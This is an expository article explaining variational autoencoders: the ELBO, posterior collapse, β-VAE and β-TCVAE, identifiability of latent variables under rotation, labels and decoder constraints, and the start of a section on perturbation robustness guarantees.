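# Interpretability and robustness of variational autoencoders

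## What a variational autoencoder is and what is claimed for it

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes each input as a probability distribution over a few hidden variables and decodes samples from that distribution back into data. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced and named the model, and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) independently presented nearly the same method. Scientists use VAEs to reduce images, spectra and molecular structures to a few numbers, and engineers use them to protect other models from tampered inputs. Both groups also hope for hidden variables that a person can interpret, outputs that change little when the input changes slightly, and some warning when an input is unlike the training data.

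### From autoencoder to VAE

An ordinary autoencoder is two networks in series. The encoder turns an input x, for example an image of 64 by 64 pixels, into a code z of perhaps ten numbers. The decoder turns z back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input about as closely as ten numbers allow. This autoencoder is deterministic because it gives each input one code, without sampling.

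Reconstruction error alone does not constrain where the codes lie. Similar images may get distant codes, and a point halfway between two codes may decode to something meaningless because the decoder was never trained on it. Kingma and Welling treated it as well known that reconstruction alone is not enough for learning useful representations. Earlier researchers had worked around this by corrupting the inputs or penalising certain kinds of code, whereas the penalty in a VAE is derived from probability theory.

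A variational autoencoder assumes that data arise in two steps. First, a value of z is drawn from a prior p(z), the distribution of the hidden numbers, or latent variables, before any input is seen. The usual choice is a standard Gaussian, in which every latent variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Then an input x is drawn from a second distribution, p(x|z). The decoder outputs the parameters of this distribution rather than an image. For black-and-white data, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white; for real-valued data, it outputs the mean of a Gaussian, and sometimes the variance too. Read as a function of z for a given x, p(x|z) is a likelihood, a score for how well that z accounts for that x. If the Gaussian has a fixed variance, the log-likelihood is (apart from a constant) minus the squared reconstruction error divided by twice the variance,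 so the old autoencoder criterion is still part of the new one.

The VAE's encoder approximates the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced a given input. Bayes' rule defines the posterior exactly, but computing it requires p(x), an integral over all possible codes that is impractical to evaluate because it contains a neural network. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent variable, and these define a Gaussian, the encoder distribution q(z|x). This treats the latent variables as independent of one another given the input, which Kingma and Welling call "just a (simplifying) choice". One encoder serves the whole dataset, whereas older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point.

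### The training objective

Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is an average over codes z drawn from the encoder distribution, so the first term is the expected log-likelihood of the original input when it is reconstructed from such a code. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder distribution is from the prior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training balances the first term, which favours narrow, well-separated codes that make inputs easy to tell apart, against the second, which favours broad, overlapping codes centred on the origin.

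The name comes from an identity that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive in a few lines. Write log p(x) as the log of p(x,z)/p(z|x), multiply and divide inside the logarithm by q(z|x), and average over the encoder distribution. The result is

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The last term cannot be negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x), the log-probability of the input under the model (statisticians call p(x) the evidence). Raising the ELBO both improves the generative model and brings the encoder closer to the true posterior. An input can have a low ELBO because it is improbable under the model or because the encoder approximates the posterior badly at that point.

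Training needs the derivative of the objective with respect to the network's weights, but the code is sampled, and a random draw by itself has no derivative. The general-purpose estimator for such cases is so noisy that Kingma and Welling judged it impractical. Their reparameterisation trick moves the randomness outside the network by drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and then computing the code as z = μ + σε. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, the code is 1.4. Raising μ by 0.01 raises the code by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises it by 0.008. The code therefore has derivatives with respect to μ and σ, and ordinary backpropagation can use them to compute the derivatives with respect to the weights. Rezende and colleagues derived equivalent rules under the name stochastic backpropagation. In Kingma and Welling's experiments, a single draw per input was enough as long as each training step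 averaged over a batch of about 100 inputs.

The divergence term needs no sampling at all when both distributions are Gaussian. Each latent variable contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386, so the KL penalty, which is half the bracket, is about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). With μ = 0 and a much more precise code, σ = 0.01, the penalty rises to about 4.1 nats. It grows without limit as σ shrinks towards zero, so a VAE cannot fall back on the single-point codes of a deterministic autoencoder.

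### Posterior collapse

The same formula gives zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1. An encoder that outputs those values for every input has zero divergence, and its codes carry no information about the inputs. In this state, called posterior collapse, the encoder distribution equals the prior. Collapse can affect all the latent variables or only some. Partial collapse is common and often harmless, since a model with more latent variables than it needs can leave the extra ones at the prior.

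*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) shows when collapse is optimal in a case simple enough to solve by hand. The data has two equally common inputs, +a and −a, and the model has one latent variable and a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance. Giving the two inputs different codes improves the ELBO only if a² is larger than the decoder's variance. Below that threshold, different codes increase the divergence term by more than they improve the reconstruction term, so the optimal encoder ignores the input.

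Posterior collapse can occur without neural networks or an approximate encoder, as Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*. They show that even the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of the latent variable. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In one of their examples, a model whose latent variable has two settings is fitted to data that form two well-separated clusters. One best-fitting solution assigns a cluster to each setting. Another fits the data equally well by letting both settings generate the entire dataset, so the latent variable carries no information about the data. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) argues that exact equality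 is too strict a definition, because in practice the posterior and prior are usually only nearly equal, and defines collapse up to a tolerance instead.

### Two modified objectives and the latent traversal

Most of the work on readable latent variables uses a VAE with altered weights on the terms of the ELBO. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, posed training as a constrained problem: maximise the expected log-likelihood while keeping the divergence from the prior below a set limit. Turning the constraint into a penalty gives

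E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. The values of interest are above 1, and in the original experiments they ranged from 4 on simple two-dimensional shapes to 250 on photographs of celebrities. A forerunner, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), had called β a temperature coefficient. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes raising β as tightening the limit on how much information the code can carry. Higgins and colleagues found that reconstructions blur as β rises, and that the latent variables become mixed again once the code has too little capacity for all the independent properties of the data.

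In Kalinin's analysis of a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, the optimum depends only on the product of β and that variance, so doubling β has the same effect on it as doubling the assumed variance of the pixel noise. With β included, a² must exceed β times the variance to pass his collapse threshold. The models in two papers that both report "β = 4" may therefore be regularized quite differently if their decoder variances differ.

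Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, asked which part of the divergence encourages disentanglement. They averaged the divergence over the training set and split it into three terms. The first is the mutual information between code and input, or how much the code reveals about which training example it came from. The second is the total correlation, the statistical dependence among the latent variables over the whole dataset. The third is the distance of each individual latent variable from its own prior. For two jointly Gaussian latent variables, the total correlation is zero if they are uncorrelated and −½ ln(1 − 0.64), about 0.51 nats, if their correlation is 0.8.

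The β-VAE multiplies all three pieces by β, including the mutual information, and so penalises the code for being informative. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues puts the extra weight on total correlation alone:

ELBO − (β − 1) × total correlation

Computing this term exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every training step, so they estimate it from small batches with a weighting formula, which introduces some bias. Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent penalty, which they estimate with an additional network.

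To find out what a latent variable does, researchers most often run a latent traversal. They encode an image, move one latent variable through a range such as −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, decode each step, and compare the outputs. If only the lighting changes, the variable appears to control lighting. When Higgins and colleagues did this with faces, the variable that turned the head in the ordinary VAE also changed the expression, the gender and the presence of glasses, while one variable in their β-VAE turned the head with much less change to anything else. A traversal shows how the decoder behaves, and the decoder can produce combinations absent from the dataset. Their chair model, for example, generated an armchair on a round office-chair base.

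### Senses of "interpretable" and "robust"

"Interpretability" and "robustness" each cover several properties that a model can have separately. A VAE is interpretable in one sense if a person can say what each latent variable stands for. In another sense, a system is interpretable if a person can tell why it produced a particular output, such as flagging a scan or rejecting a part. Readable latent variables may help with this but are not enough, since a classifier can combine ten well-labelled inputs in a way that nobody can follow. Higgins and colleagues used a narrower sense than either, tying interpretability to whether a simple linear classifier could use the latent code.

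A VAE may be called robust to adversarial perturbations, to random noise, or to a change in the data. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input chosen to cause a large change in the output. Random noise is usually much easier to withstand because it is not chosen to exploit a weak point. The data may change when, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner and every image shifts a little. Robustness to one of these is little evidence of robustness to the others. For VAEs, researchers must also decide how much change in the output counts as failure, because a reconstruction changes slightly under any perturbation, whereas a classifier's prediction either flips or stays the same.

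### Four claims

Claim (a) is that a factorised prior, one in which the latent variables are independent, makes each latent variable correspond to a separate property of the data. This is called disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a hypothesis about β above 1. They reasoned that at least some properties of the data vary independently, that the divergence term favours independent latent variables, and that a code of limited capacity has to be efficient. The most efficient code would then give each property its own variable. Chen and colleagues made the claim more specific by attributing the β-VAE's success to the penalty on total correlation.

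Latent variables can be independent without being disentangled. The 2017 paper notes that classical methods such as principal component analysis also yield uncorrelated or independent variables, which need not correspond to anything a person would name. It would therefore count against claim (a) if models with low total correlation still had single latent variables that responded to several properties at once. It would also count against the claim if retraining from a different random start gave an equally good fit but divided the properties up differently. These outcomes are worth looking for because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) summarises the known limit that, without supervision or further assumptions, the data generally fix the latent variables only up to rotation and rescaling.

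Claim (b) is about the noise in the code. During training, the decoder receives samples scattered around μ and has to reproduce the same input reasonably well from all of them. A small perturbation that shifts μ by less than the width of this scatter should therefore give codes that still decode to roughly the right output. Kalinin makes the more general claim that the stochastic encoder and the regularisation encourage a smooth representation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) states the version about perturbations most clearly. It cites earlier findings that VAEs resist perturbations better than deterministic autoencoders, and it connects larger encoder variances with larger margins of safety. It also acknowledges that successful attacks exist.

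A fair test of (b) compares a VAE with a deterministic autoencoder of the same architecture and similar reconstruction quality. If the two fail at the same perturbation size, the noise has not improved robustness. One could also check how much the encoder amplifies small input changes. The argument assumes that a small change in x produces a small change in μ relative to σ, but the scatter of samples trains the decoder. An encoder that turns tiny input changes into shifts of many σ would therefore break the argument even if the decoder were perfectly smooth. The decoder's smoothness can also be uneven. In Kalinin's two-input model, the best decoder switches from one output to the other across a transition zone of finite width, and lowering β narrows that zone.

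Claim (c) is that the likelihood exposes unfamiliar inputs. A VAE models p(x), so it assigns a probability density to every input, and an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, should receive a low density. A threshold on the ELBO, standing in for log p(x), would then catch it. This claim has a less definite origin than the others and is an inference from treating the VAE as a density model. Kingma and Welling wanted a model of p(x) for tasks such as removing noise from images and filling in missing regions. In their 2019 introduction, they rated VAEs as better density models, by the likelihood criterion, than generative adversarial networks, a rival family of image generators. Higgins and colleagues mentioned novelty detection, but as a possible benefit of disentangled codes.

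The inference would fail if a VAE trained on one kind of image gave equal or higher likelihoods to images of another kind. Because the ELBO combines log p(x) with the encoder's approximation error, a detector could also work only because the encoder's approximation is poor on the inputs it flags, even though p(x) does not distinguish them. Such a detector would be usable but would provide poor support for (c).

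Claim (d) is that the encoder variance indicates how uncertain the model is about an input. It follows from Kingma and Welling's view of the encoder as a distribution over the codes that could have produced the input. A blurred digit is compatible with more codes than a sharp one, so its σ should be larger. Rezende and colleagues named uncertainty estimation among the purposes of probabilistic models in general. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) measures uncertainty by averaging σ over the latent variables. For natural images, it averages only over the informative ones, which excludes collapsed variables, whose σ is 1 whatever the input. Because the network's weights stay fixed, σ reflects uncertainty about the code but not the possibility that training produced the wrong network.

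If (d) holds, σ should rise as an image is degraded, and the model should make larger errors on inputs with large σ. *ELVAE* (2026), which studies a related model with an additional layer of uncertainty, stresses that the model's definition guarantees that the variance exists but that only data can show whether it predicts reliability. The spread of the code is also different from the spread of the output. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures the spread of the output as the pixel-by-pixel variance across 30 decoded samples. The two spreads can disagree wherever the decoder responds weakly to a noisy latent variable.

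For claim (b), it is enough that σ is large compared with the shifts a perturbation can cause, even if σ is the same for every input. Claim (d), however, requires σ to vary between inputs.

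## When mathematics allows latent variables to be read

Contrary to claim (a), a factorised prior does not necessarily give each property of the data its own latent variable. A model with two latent variables is enough to show why.

### The rotation argument

Suppose a VAE draws discs and its two latent variables are perfectly readable: z₁ sets the horizontal position and z₂ sets the size. Under the standard Gaussian prior they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes through 45° and define

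w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero. Because w₁ and w₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so the pair follows the same standard Gaussian as z₁, z₂.

A second decoder can take w, rotate it back through 45° and pass the result to the first decoder. The two models then produce every disc with the same probability. Since they define the same p(x), no amount of data can distinguish them. In the second model, though, raising w₁ by 1 with w₂ fixed raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.71 each, so the disc moves and grows at the same time. Both priors have a total correlation of zero, so independence gives no reason to prefer the first model, which is the readable one.

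Latent variables can be mixed without changing their joint distribution even when the prior lacks rotational symmetry, as with a uniform distribution over a square. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for any factorised prior that has a density over two or more latent variables. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the latent space to itself for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each output of f depends on every input.

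The proof uses the rotation again. Each latent variable first passes through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which makes it standard Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries then mixes the variables, and reversing the first two steps restores the original prior. Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, and each gives a different f.

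The data x alone are not enough to determine whether z or f(z) generated them. A code learned from x that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the recovery of independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture, is impossible in general. Locatello and colleagues regard the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives as their main addition.

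The theorem is stated for factorised priors, and Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extend the non-uniqueness to correlated ones. The theorem also makes two assumptions that real training may not meet: the generative model can be arbitrary, so the decoder can absorb f, and models are compared only by p(x). Locatello and colleagues state that success in practice remains possible if the model and the data have suitable structure, and they ran a large benchmark to see how often it happens.

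### Why VAEs often find sensible axes

VAE training maximises the ELBO, which is lower than log p(x) by the divergence of the encoder distribution from the true posterior. Rotating the latent variables does not change log p(x) but can change this gap. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) show in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the ELBO is also unchanged if the encoder can rotate its output distribution to match. The usual encoder cannot, because it outputs one variance per latent variable and no covariances. Designers probably chose this form for convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

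Suppose that for some input the true posterior is Gaussian, with variances 0.01 and 0.25 along the two latent axes and no covariance. An uncorrelated encoder can match it exactly, so the gap is zero. After a 45° rotation, the posterior is a narrow ellipse diagonal to the axes. Each variable now has variance 0.13, and the correlation between them is 0.92 in absolute value, which an uncorrelated encoder cannot represent.

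The best it can do follows from the precisions, the inverses of the variances, which are 100 and 4 in the original axes. Along each rotated axis the precision is their average, 52, and the uncorrelated Gaussian with the smallest divergence has variance 1/52, or about 0.019, in both directions. This is a circle slightly wider than the ellipse is across its narrow direction and much shorter than the ellipse is along its length. The remaining divergence is

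½ ln(52 × 52 / (100 × 4)) = ln(52/20) ≈ 0.96 nats

The rotated model explains the data equally well, but its ELBO is 0.96 nats lower for this input, so training favors the original axes. This gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the precisions' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. With variances of 0.01 and 0.02, the gap is only about 0.06 nats. With equal variances, it is zero and the axes are arbitrary, because the posterior is a circle, which looks the same after any rotation.

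Kumar and Poole turned this into a general condition. With a standard Gaussian prior and a posterior that the encoder can represent, every rotation of the latent variables leaves the ELBO unchanged only if that posterior is Gaussian with equal variances. If all the variances differ, the only such changes that preserve the ELBO are reordering the latent variables and flipping their signs. The construction of Locatello and colleagues would therefore normally change the ELBO of a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior. Kumar and Poole also trained many small VAEs on two-dimensional data to different degrees of convergence and measured the angle between the true and the learned axes. With an uncorrelated encoder, the runs with the highest ELBO settled on a single orientation. They note that this isn't guaranteed for models whose training stops short of the optimum, which may be one reason retraining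 from a new random start can give different latent variables.

For a linear decoder, the preferred axes are known exactly. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a decoder that multiplies the code by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to every pixel. Maximum likelihood alone recovers the space spanned by the leading principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, but does not determine the rotation of the latent axes within it. With an uncorrelated encoder, maximizing the ELBO makes each column of the matrix a different scaled principal component, provided that the variances along the components differ. The posterior variance of each latent variable is then the noise variance divided by the data variance along its component. The posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.25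 in the worked example would arise from components whose data variances are 100 and 4 times the noise variance.

Near any one code, a nonlinear neural decoder is approximately linear, with its Jacobian as the matrix. Column j of the Jacobian gives the change in the output per unit change in latent variable j. Rolínek and colleagues used this approximation to study how the encoder's noise affects the reconstruction. Noise of variance σ² in one latent variable adds a squared error of σ² times the squared length of its column. For latent variables in active use, the divergence term limits how small the product of the σ's can be, so at that limit, reducing the noise in one variable requires increasing it in another. Training therefore leads to less noise in the variables with longer columns.

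In their example the decoder sends (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y), so the columns of its matrix have squared lengths 50 and 3. If the product of the two σ's is fixed at 1, the smallest possible noise error is 2√(50 × 3), about 24.5. After a 45° rotation the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to about 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, and a rotation that made them so would lower the error to 23.2. This is because rotating the latent space does not change the area that the two columns span, and for a given area the product of their lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular. The theorem of Rolínek and colleagues extends this to nonlinear decoders, one input at a time, but it holds the quality of the noise-free reconstruction fixed and optimises only the rotation and the noise. They describe the argument as somewhat indirect.

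Their experiment supports it more directly. They trained a β-VAE once with the usual uncorrelated encoder and once with an encoder that could output covariances. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known position, size and orientation, allowing covariances cut the average disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A deterministic autoencoder scored 0.09. The decoder's distance from orthogonality rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of an untrained random decoder. The uncorrelated encoder clearly matters, although 0.33 is still far from one latent variable per factor.

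### Axes of variance and axes of meaning

The mechanism selects perpendicular directions along which the data vary by different amounts. This selection does not depend on what caused the variation, so it can pick the wrong axes even when the true factors are independent.

Suppose photographs of a wall differ in the brightness of a lamp, a, and the paleness of the paint, b, which are independent and standard Gaussian. Each factor adds its own pattern to the pixels, and the two patterns have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 between them. If there is little pixel noise, the principal components are the sum and the difference of the patterns, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. By the result for linear VAEs, the best latent variables are then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, up to order and sign. This is the 45° mixture from the disc example, but here it gives a higher ELBO than separate latent variables for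 a and b. A latent traversal of the first variable would show the wall getting lighter, and a viewer could easily label it "brightness" without noticing that it mixes the effects of the lamp and the paint.

Sometimes the axes of variance do have a meaning. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the VAEs that text-to-image generators use to compress pictures. Removing the correlations between colours in natural images gives one axis for brightness and two for opposed colours, red–green and blue–yellow, which also match early human colour vision. In VAEs trained with only three latent channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opposed colours, as Rolínek and colleagues would predict. However, deterministic autoencoders with three channels did the same, even though their objective favours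 no orientation, so the uncorrelated encoder cannot be the whole explanation. With more channels, colours were spread across several of them, and recovering the three axes required a separate principal component analysis of how each channel affected colour.

In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, Shi (2026) found another mismatch on dSprites. Factors with few possible values, such as shape and scale, tended to merge into one latent variable, while a continuous factor such as horizontal position could be spread over several. Researchers have also deliberately altered datasets so that the axes of variance do not match the known factors.

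### Labels as a source of identifiability

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes several grades of recoverability for latent variables. In the strongest, each learned variable is one true factor times a constant, in some order, such as 2z₃, −z₁ and 0.5z₂. In a weaker grade, each learned variable is an invertible function of one factor, so its scale may be stretched unevenly. Under affine identifiability, the learned variables may be weighted sums of several factors. Together they keep all the information, but no single variable can be read by itself. A rotation of the latent variables mixes the factors in this way.

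The best-known way to reach a readable grade is to give the model a second observation u for each input, such as a class label or a time segment. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) replace the fixed prior with one that depends on u and call the result an identifiable VAE, or iVAE. To see how u helps, suppose that two latent variables both have variance 1 when the label is A, but variances of 4 and 0.25 when it is B. Rotating them by 45° is undetectable in the data labelled A but produces a covariance of −1.875 in the data labelled B, which violates the model's assumption that the latent variables are independent under every label.

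The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Given u, the latent variables are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.
- The decoder is injective, meaning that different codes never give the same noise-free output. The observation noise is independent of the code and satisfies a mild technical condition.
- The label takes at least nk + 1 values whose effects on the prior are sufficiently different, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of parameters that the label can change in each. Five Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change need 11 label values.

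Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. However, if the variables are Gaussian and the label shifts only their means, the data still cannot determine their rotation, because rotated Gaussians of equal variance remain independent and the means can rotate with them. The theorem therefore does not apply when images are labelled by class and each class is assumed to have its own centre but the same spread.

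Khemakhem and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data that met the assumptions, with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples. The average correlation between true and recovered variables exceeded 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. Training is guaranteed to find the right answer only with unlimited data, successful optimisation and an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and an uncorrelated Gaussian encoder is unlikely to meet that last condition. The published paper also extended the identifiability result to discrete data, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that a similar result may hold.

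A practitioner can count the label values, but it is harder to know whether the labels change the prior in enough different ways, because the evidence comes from a prior fitted on the assumption that the model is right. Independence given the label is an assumption about unobserved factors, and domain knowledge will often suggest it is false. If u is a patient's age group, for instance, body weight and blood pressure may still be related within each group. Inspection can sometimes rule out injectivity. For example, a square rotated by 90° looks the same, so no decoder of such images is injective in orientation.

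Later work uses other kinds of information as the label. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, a 2026 paper on learning the dynamics of physical systems, uses which recordings came from the same system, which a laboratory can check in its own records. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) shows that variation across known domains can replace overall independence of the latent variables, but still assumes independence within each domain. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses experimental interventions on cells. Its theorem recovers one block of latent variables up to order and scale, and allows causal relations among the variables if these are linear. The paper assumes linearity mainly for simplicity and practicality. The experimenter knows which intervention each cell received but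 has no direct way to confirm that unobserved causes combine linearly. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) examines when structure learned from observed attributes carries over to attributes absent from the training data.

Scientists often have a more informative kind of label, a measurement of the factor itself. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) built a VAE that uses such measurements and applied it to datasets that included astronomical simulations. Each measured factor gets its own latent variable, whose prior is a narrow Gaussian centred on the measured value. The remaining latent variables keep a standard Gaussian prior and may stay entangled with one another, while penalties discourage them from duplicating the measured factors. Because supervision gives the measured factors' latent variables their meaning, that meaning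 is easy to check by encoding labelled examples kept out of training and comparing each of these variables with its measurement. Unmeasured factors have no such supervision and can't be checked this way.

### Restrictions on the decoder

Without labels, identifiability has to come from limits on how the latent variables produce the data. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, showed that a VAE imposes one such limit by itself. As the decoder's noise becomes small, and with the best possible encoder, the ELBO approaches

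log p(x) − [sum of the logs of the Jacobian's column lengths − log |det J|]

where |det J| is the volume that the columns span. The bracket is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Take two orthogonal columns of lengths 10 and 2, measured in units of the pixel noise. The product of the lengths and the area are both 20. After a 45° rotation each column has length √52, the product is 52 and the area is still 20, so the bracket is ln(52/20), the same 0.96 nats as in the worked example. Earlier arguments had relied on linear decoders or on approximations around a point, whereas this result holds for nonlinear decoders and comes with a bound on the error.

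The penalty helps recover the true factors only if the process that generated the data also has orthogonal columns, so that each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the others. The lamp and the paint violate this condition. Even when it holds, full identifiability has been proved only for special cases such as conformal maps, which preserve angles. More generally, the condition is known to exclude some standard counterexamples and to give local identifiability. The derivation also assumes an invertible decoder with as many latent variables as data dimensions, which nearly all VAEs used on images lack.

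The experiments suggest that the idea still holds when some of these assumptions are not met. Reizinger and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on images of sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which causes problems for symmetrical objects. In their best model, the correlations between true and learned factors were 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989. On synthetic data, recovery worsened when they altered the generating process so that its columns were no longer orthogonal. They suspect that they succeeded largely because they chose suitable data.

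Measuring the columns of a trained decoder gives only weak evidence that those of the true generating process are orthogonal, because training pushes the decoder's columns towards orthogonality either way. The generating process can be checked directly only when it is a simulator, by changing each parameter slightly and testing whether the resulting changes in the output are perpendicular. It is also uncertain whether the small-noise condition holds in practice. For a β-VAE, the theory needs the decoder's noise variance multiplied by β to be small, and raising β increases this product. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether common practice meets the condition.

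Weaker restrictions give weaker results. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) relies on a theorem by Kivva and colleagues for models with a mixture prior and a piecewise affine decoder, such as a ReLU network. Under these conditions, the latent variables are identifiable up to an invertible affine map, which the paper notes is not semantic disentanglement. This is enough for the paper's causal effect estimation, which needs only the relative geometry of the codes. A practitioner can build a model of this form, but the theorem also requires the true generating process to have it.

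*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies a model of binary data in which each output applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the latent variables. It leaves the prior unspecified. As the number of outputs p grows, the difference between any two equally good decoders, after a suitable rotation aligns them, shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. Users can easily count the outputs, but the result also depends on regularity conditions on the true model, which is unknown. Methods that do not reconstruct the input can also leave the rotation undetermined. *DSReg* (2026), which looks for conditions that identify individual variables, starts from a theorem by Klindt and colleagues showing that one such method, LeJEPA, recovers the latent process only up to a rotation in a Gaussian setting.

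### Posterior collapse as non-identifiability

In all these results the latent variables carry information, and the difficulty is finding the right axes. Under posterior collapse they carry no information, so there is nothing to align. A theorem by Wang and colleagues links collapse to a likelihood that is constant in the latent variable. They also call this non-identifiability, but they mean only that changing the latent variable in the fitted model does not change the likelihood. The rotated disc model is identifiable by this definition, since w₁ and w₂ both alter the picture, but its axes are not identifiable in the sense that Khemakhem and colleagues use.

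Whether a latent variable can be read depends on the data as well as the model. Wang and colleagues fit a model with two cluster settings to data that contain only one cluster. A best fit can place both settings on that cluster, so the setting gives no information about the input.

In the linear model, the exact likelihood can have local maxima at which some latent variables are unused, and Lucas and colleagues found that the ELBO adds no new ones. This counts against the common explanation that the ELBO's divergence term causes collapse. The decoder's noise variance determines whether training can get stuck at these maxima. For example, if the data have variances of 4 and 0.5 along two principal components and the noise variance is fixed at 1, the noise already accounts for more variation than the second component contains, so the model gains nothing by encoding it. Kalinin derived the same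 kind of threshold for two inputs. If training also learns the noise variance, the collapsed solutions become saddle points, from which further training can escape. Experiments by Lucas and colleagues indicate that the noise variance plays a similar role in deep VAEs, so it is one of the first settings to check when latent variables go unused.

Wang and colleagues propose to remove the problem by using a decoder that is injective for every setting of its weights. They build it from Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions. A strictly increasing function of one variable never takes the same value twice, and the gradient of a strictly convex function has the same property in several variables. The model trains on the ordinary ELBO, and in their experiments it reduced collapse more than existing methods did. A designer can guarantee that the network is injective, but not that the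 process that generated the data is.

An injective decoder does not determine the latent axes, because it remains injective when preceded by a rotation. Injectivity also does not guarantee an informative encoder. Wang and colleagues note that an overly restrictive encoder family can collapse even when the exact posterior does not. Labels do not always prevent the encoder from becoming uninformative either, as Ganguli and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that iVAEs sometimes ignore the observations. An iVAE's encoder receives the label along with the input, so it can reduce the divergence term to zero by reproducing the prior for that label and ignoring the input.

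## Guarantees on how far a perturbation can change the output

Claim (b), that noise in the code protects the output from small changes to the input, needs a different kind of proof from the identifiability theorems. A guarantee needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, a limit on how much the output may then change and, because a VAE samples its code, a probability that the change stays within that limit.

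### Why the definition for classifiers fails

A classifier's robustness margin at an input is the radius of the largest ball around that input in which the predicted class stays the same. A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on this radius. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the bound from the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is 4, and a perturbation can shrink it by at most 8 times its own length, then no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the class. Another review, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), notes that once the constant is known, calculating the bound takes no more computation than running the model once.

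A VAE has no class to preserve. Because almost any perturbation changes its reconstruction slightly, the ball in which the output stays exactly the same has radius zero, and sampling makes the output vary even when the input does not. Camuto and colleagues therefore defined r-robustness. A model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original output:

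P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½

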